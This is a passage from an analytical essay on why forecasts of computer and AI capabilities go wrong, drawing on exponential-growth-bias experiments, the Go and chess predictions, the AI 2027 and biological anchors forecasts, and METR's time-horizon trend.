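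Doubling times helped less when participants had to judge a change in the rate of growth. When asked how many cases slowing the epidemic from the faster rate to the slower one would prevent, 94% of participants given growth rates were biased, as were 87% of those given doubling times. A related study, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that most people's estimates of this effect were smaller than the difference between their own answers for fast and slow growth. Forecasts of computing involve the same kind of judgment. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, the gain over 20 years falls from about 1,000-fold to about 100-fold.

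Instruction can help too. In a second study, Lammers and colleagues gave some participants a three-sentence reminder that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants' estimates followed the true curve more closely, though still imperfectly. In a third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one step.

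Breaking the task into steps did not help in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments. When people extrapolated year by year, they used the same growth factor at each step, and it was too small. Lammers and colleagues probably got a different result because they told participants the doubling time and made each step exactly one doubling long, so participants only had to multiply by two.

People also estimate better when a series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students shrinking series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The typical student took 54 to 65% of the true rate into account, and the best quarter answered correctly. For a quantity that changes 2.5-fold a year, the typical error after five more years under the model is a factor of about 37 for a rising series and about 3 for a falling one. Someone who asks how much a fixed calculation will cost in ten years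 may therefore get a better answer than someone who asks how many calculations a dollar will buy.

A chart with a logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and almost without bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants underestimated epidemic curves most when the scale was linear and came much closer when it was logarithmic.

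*The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead readers when they do not suit the context. A logarithmic chart, for example, makes a thousandfold increase look gentle, and a reader who ignores the labels may conclude that little is happening.

Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants a chart of how $100 grows at the relevant interest rates, which made some of the questions almost trivial. These participants did no better on later questions than the 384 who had no chart. Levy and Tasoff suspect that people who would have used the chart were already using other tools.

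### Do experts make the same mistake?

Training does not seem to remove the intuitive bias. In the 1975 experiments, people with relevant experience gave larger answers, but they were hardly more sensitive to how fast the series grew. Lammers and colleagues cite several later studies that found the bias in people with mathematical skill or experience of growth processes. An expert who relies on a quick impression of where computers are heading could well make the same mistake.

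However, experts often calculate growth instead of guessing. Rivest did so for his time-lock puzzle, and Lenstra for the length of encryption keys. Such experts resemble the calculator users in Levy and Tasoff's experiment, whose answers were nearly right. None of the experiments described here tested whether exponential growth bias affects judgments of technical feasibility. The evidence on why experts misjudge feasibility is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from individual cases that people remember because the judgment was wrong.

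The best-documented reason people underestimate progress is that they assume the present method won't improve. A better method made Rivest's 1977 factoring estimate obsolete within about a year. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take 90 years to match that gain, so even a perfect forecast of hardware growth would not have made the estimate accurate. Lighthill made the same mistake when he failed to allow for programs that learn from examples. These two cases don't show how common the mistake is.

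Experts may also not know how much computing power a task needs. Moravec's and Sandberg's estimates for the human brain, for example, differ by about 13 years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every two years. Such an error can make a forecast too early or too late, but exponential growth bias can only make it too late. Moravec's 1976 forecast was much too early, so its error must have had some other cause.

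Some experts doubt that the trend will last. Their low forecasts can look like exponential growth bias, but the doubt may be reasonable. Most exponential growth, including that of epidemics, eventually slows, and people who expected processor clock speeds to stop rising were right. Wagenaar and Timmers excluded such doubts by asking what would happen if growth continued "uninhibited". Forecasts about computers rarely include that condition, so a low forecast alone does not show whether the forecaster misunderstood the growth or expected it to end. Brooks and others expressed such doubts, but that does not show how much the doubts affected their judgments.

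The last possible cause is that people fail to see thresholds. In chess, for example, the ratings of programs rose steadily, so anyone who plotted them could have drawn a straight line through them, which Ciccione and colleagues found people do well. Exponential growth bias would not have distorted this forecast. But people who watched only matches against champions had no such line to extend, and neither does someone who tests a language model only on whole answers. Either observer could understand the growth of computing power perfectly and still see no sign that success was near. This shows how the mistake could arise, but it is not evidence that experts reasoned this way.

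Researchers could separate these causes with a fairly simple experiment. They would give experts a description of a method, the number of operations it needs, the rate at which hardware improves, and the assumption that this improvement will continue, then ask when the task will take less than a day. Experts who still gave dates that were much too late would show exponential growth bias. If their dates were about right, the researchers could withhold one piece of information at a time to see which one experts usually get wrong.

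## How forecasts of what computers could do turned out

Past forecasts are more direct evidence than laboratory experiments. Some greatly overestimated what computers would be able to do, and others greatly underestimated it. One of the most careful forecasters was roughly right about hardware, but her forecast was still wrong because she misjudged how quickly methods would improve.

### Go and chess

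In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game. A Go player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had a simple formula for telling who was ahead, so Fotland had taught his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas by hand.

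DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. In an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, the reporter who had quoted Hut recalled explaining in 1997, 19 years before Lee's defeat, why humans would long remain the champions.

The 1997 article also contains the figures for a forecast based on hardware alone. By its estimate, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even if it skipped unpromising lines of play. Cutting that to three minutes would take 18 doublings in speed. If speed doubles every two years, that takes 36 years, until 2033. This forecast is 17 years too late but much closer than Hut's.

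However, it would have been close for the wrong reason. According to the article, such a search would not have helped much because the program could not judge the positions it reached. AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to judge positions and pick promising moves. Fotland was right that a program had to recognise patterns, but people did not have to write those patterns down.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, made the opposite mistake. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. At the average rate Thompson and colleagues measured, the computing power of chess programs grew about 25-fold in the first ten years and about 400,000-fold over all forty. Programmers already knew how to make a computer play chess by searching through possible moves, so Simon's main error was underestimating how much computing power this needed.

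In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The forecast missed by a wide margin, and faster computers alone would not have made it come true, because nobody in 1985 knew how to program most of that work.

### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to predict AI test scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants. Most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, which made the group far more optimistic about AI than most people.

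The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which became available while the survey was running. The last column shows the median participant's expected gain divided by the actual gain.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
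| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the best known score at the time was 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the error larger. On Cybench, some participants did not extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

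Participants overestimated scores only on SWE-bench Verified, probably in part because the test was faulty. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about one-sixth of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%.

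Participants' forecasts were least accurate on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and tripled it, as the more optimistic participants did with the figure they were given, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. One participant wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

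Other forecasters overestimated revenue. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year projected for 2026 in a well-known set of predictions from 2024. The highest count in March was about $60 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so the size of the error depends heavily on the month in which it is measured.

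More conventional experts have been too cautious about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with excellent forecasting records. The median forecast was that the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14%, but a model reached 33% on one set of those problems.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a scenario in 2021 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate. But AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear.

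AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading company's value would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, after six months, which is a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

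Overall, the group found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rapid automation that the scenario places 21 to 33 months after publication would come 32 to 51 months after it, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The 65% figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew as fast as predicted. The largest training run may be an exception, since the group believes that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. The scenario would have seemed nearly on schedule to someone who looked only at computing power, but it predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

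Part of the shortfall arose because the writers later lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI companies in early 2025. A reply to criticism in Second Thoughts attributes the very low score on this measure mostly to that revision, not to slow progress since then. The graph of coding ability published with the scenario also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace predicted by the forecasting model behind it.

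In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and found a pace of 70 to 90%. That does not show that progress accelerated, because the group had removed the predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It also graded its own work both times, though it published its calculations.

The writers may have forecast well even if the pace is below 100%. Astral Codex Ten's introduction suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that they saw only about one chance in five that events would move faster. If they judged the odds correctly, events will move more slowly than such a scenario four times out of five.

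The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a great deal. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the group headlined an update with the claim that the "intelligence explosion" now looked likely in 2027 after all. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to judge these forecasts by their dates alone.

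### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the future of AI, published the most influential forecast based on computing power since Moravec's. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, then calculated when developers would have that much. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examines what went wrong with the forecast.

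Cotra gave weights to several "anchors", or possible compute requirements, instead of relying on a single estimate of the brain. In some, a network with the computing power of a brain learns tasks that take seconds, hours or years. The most extreme is the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. The central requirement was about twelve powers of ten above the compute used for GPT-3, the largest language model of the time.

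The next step was to project how fast effective compute would grow. Alexander compares the projected growth rates with Epoch AI's later measurements, using an analysis that also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the forecast.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Physical training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

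The forecast for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Both forecasters were close on spending and on the price of computing, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Measured in doublings, algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, and physical compute accounted for the rest.

Five years of 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 600, while 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 140,000. An increase of twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra's full calculation, which allowed for many possible requirements, gave a median date in the early 2050s. When Alexander's source put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

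Cotra's explanation of her estimate, which Alexander quotes, supports his account. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was the AlexNet study, in which the required compute halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can improve a method faster when they have a clear test to aim at, and nobody could yet test progress toward human-level AI directly. A gain of 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice as long as in her source. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the other 70% was already in the source. Alexander attributes that part to the choice of matching AlexNet, which was an easy target. Erdil and Besiroglu found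 that an easy target lowers the estimated rate.

The measured rate of 3.0 is also an estimate, but Cotra's figure was much too low even compared with the lower rate of 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues found. The comparison shows that some of her inputs were wrong. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI whose date she forecast, so the belief that her date was about twenty years too late still rests on newer forecasts.

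Alexander's figures do not quite support his conclusion that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms supplied 46% of the doublings in effective compute. Cotra's hardware forecast was nearly correct but left out almost half the growth, which shows the risk of forecasting from the hardware trend alone.

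Critics had noticed the weak point in Cotra's forecast. In an early review, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithmic progress as a doubtful one. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had treated such rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. As a result, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

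### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who do not want to guess the brain's computing power can extrapolate what AI systems already do. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe how METR calculates it. The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long a human expert takes for each. METR then fits each model's successes and failures to

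**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),**

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, since p is 50% when t = h. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. A model with a horizon of two hours is thus not reliable on two-hour tasks, nor does it necessarily spend two hours on them.

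METR found in 2025 that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks (measured by how long they take people) that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A table from January 2026 listed a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It also gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR then corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

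The projected date for month-long tasks depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 more doublings. A model would reach that horizon in spring 2028 if the doubling time is seven months, in spring 2027 if it is four months, and in early 2027 if it is 89 days. In a 2025 study, METR predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

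METR has since run out of sufficiently long tasks. In spring 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with its present tasks. If a model completes almost every task, METR has too few failures to estimate the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. Writing longer tasks is expensive because experts have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

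Even people who follow this measure closely have underestimated it. One forecaster predicted in mid-January 2026 how long the horizon would be by the end of the year, and by early March already considered the prediction too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

### Should forecasters extrapolate?

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolation in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes to those who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because there were few cases. Extending METR's trend, he expected models to complete eight-hour tasks by mid-2026, and on METR's measure they did so by February that year.

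Ge and colleagues argue that the same data fit a slowdown equally well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like exponential growth and then levels off, to 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, was in June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error against the measured horizons was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

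That comparison favours the sigmoid more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20% on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 1,024 to the sum of squared errors, but predicting eight minutes for a horizon of four adds only 16. Which curve fits better therefore depends on a few recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

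The simple sigmoid's forecast soon failed. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so the curve should level off at no more than about twice GPT-5's horizon, or roughly seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks this forecast first among premature predictions of a slowdown, ahead of forecasts that solar power's growth would slow.

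Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. One can speed up while the other levels off, so overall ability may appear to grow exponentially for years. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

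In the simplified version of the model used for the proofs, the product's percentage growth is the sum of its factors' percentage growth. Each factor's growth only slows, so the product's growth should slow too. But METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fuller version fitted to the data can account for this because, in that version, reasoning starts adding to ability only when developers begin training for it.

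The fuller model gives nearly the same predictions as METR's exponential until July 2026. The two diverge only afterwards, and by then the best AI models had already passed the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, so METR's measurements cannot yet show which is more accurate. Ge and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on whether developers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, which cannot be predicted by fitting a curve to past scores. McCarthy similarly objected that progress depends on ideas.

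Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that this alone does not tell anyone when. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

**t / (a + t).**

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years ago, so the rule gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. But the faster growth in METR's horizon began only in 2024, and for a trend two and a half years old the chance is 44%. The rule also works poorly when somebody knows what drives a trend. In 2004, after 33 years of rising processor clock speeds, it gave only a 6% chance that the rise would end within two years, but engineers who knew that the voltage could not fall much further had good reason to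 expect the rise to end.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks that extrapolating from AI's present abilities usually underestimates what it will be able to do. He says the method works well for tasks that AI can already partly do, but fails for tasks that it cannot yet do at all. In 2012, for example, Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentions neither programming nor mathematics.

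Recent results in mathematics support Erdil's point. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but corrections on that scale could not explain most of the rise.

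Growth in training compute probably doesn't explain most of the improvement either. The odds of a correct answer rose nearly 800-fold in 14 months. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, an easier test, that rise would take more than 100 million times as much training compute. At its recent pace, training compute grows only six- or sevenfold in 14 months. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and newer models also use more inference compute, but better training methods must have contributed a good deal.

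For tasks that AI cannot do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from the brain, as Moravec and Cotra did. He estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person has about a billion seconds to learn by age 30, for a total of 10²⁴. Training runs had passed that total by about 2023, so he concludes that developers still lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

To estimate when developers might find such a method, Erdil asks how much computation the search would take. He assumes that AI research has so far used up to 10³⁰ operations, that evolution could not have used more than 10⁴⁵, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 powers of ten between them. If the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15, for a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance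 is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the upper limit for evolution's search were 10³⁶ operations, the same reasoning would give 50% before any allowance for error. Extrapolating test scores at least gives forecasts that people can check within a year.

### Which forecasts people remember

People remember Hut's estimate of a hundred years and Rivest's of 40 quadrillion because both proved badly wrong. They rarely retell a correct prediction that computers would remain unable to do something. Suppose that experts call 100 tasks impossible and that computers do 20 of them within two decades. If people retell half of the 20 claims that failed and one in 40 of the 80 that held, the retold claims will include 10 that failed and 2 that held. Anyone judging from those 12 would conclude that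 experts are wrong more than 80% of the time, although the true figure is 20%.

A claim that a task is impossible can be refuted at any time but never conclusively confirmed, so the share of such claims that have failed can only rise. Optimistic forecasts with a deadline, by contrast, can fail when the deadline passes even if what they predicted happens a few years later.

Failed optimistic forecasts are easy to find when someone has recorded them. *2025 in AI predictions* collects predictions about that year from named people and grades them. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction the collection rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, and none did. A 60% forecast should fail four times in ten, so one failure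 is little evidence against it, and judging forecasters fairly takes many predictions from each.

To sample claims of infeasibility fairly, researchers would need a source that was not chosen for its errors, such as every article about computing in one journal over ten years. They would record each statement that computers could not do a task, or would not do it before some date, along with optimistic statements from the same articles, and check them all after a fixed number of years. They would also record whether each writer blamed slow machines or the lack of a method. If the popular explanation, growth in computing power, is right, claims that blamed slow machines should have turned out wrong much more often than claims that blamed a missing method.

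In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did something similar for a narrower subject, collecting 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. But the collection includes only forecasts that people had preserved, and it does not cover claims that particular tasks were impossible. The AI Digest survey avoids the first problem because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. However, it covers only one year, and its questions are about tests that AI developers were already trying to pass, not tasks that most experts considered hopeless.
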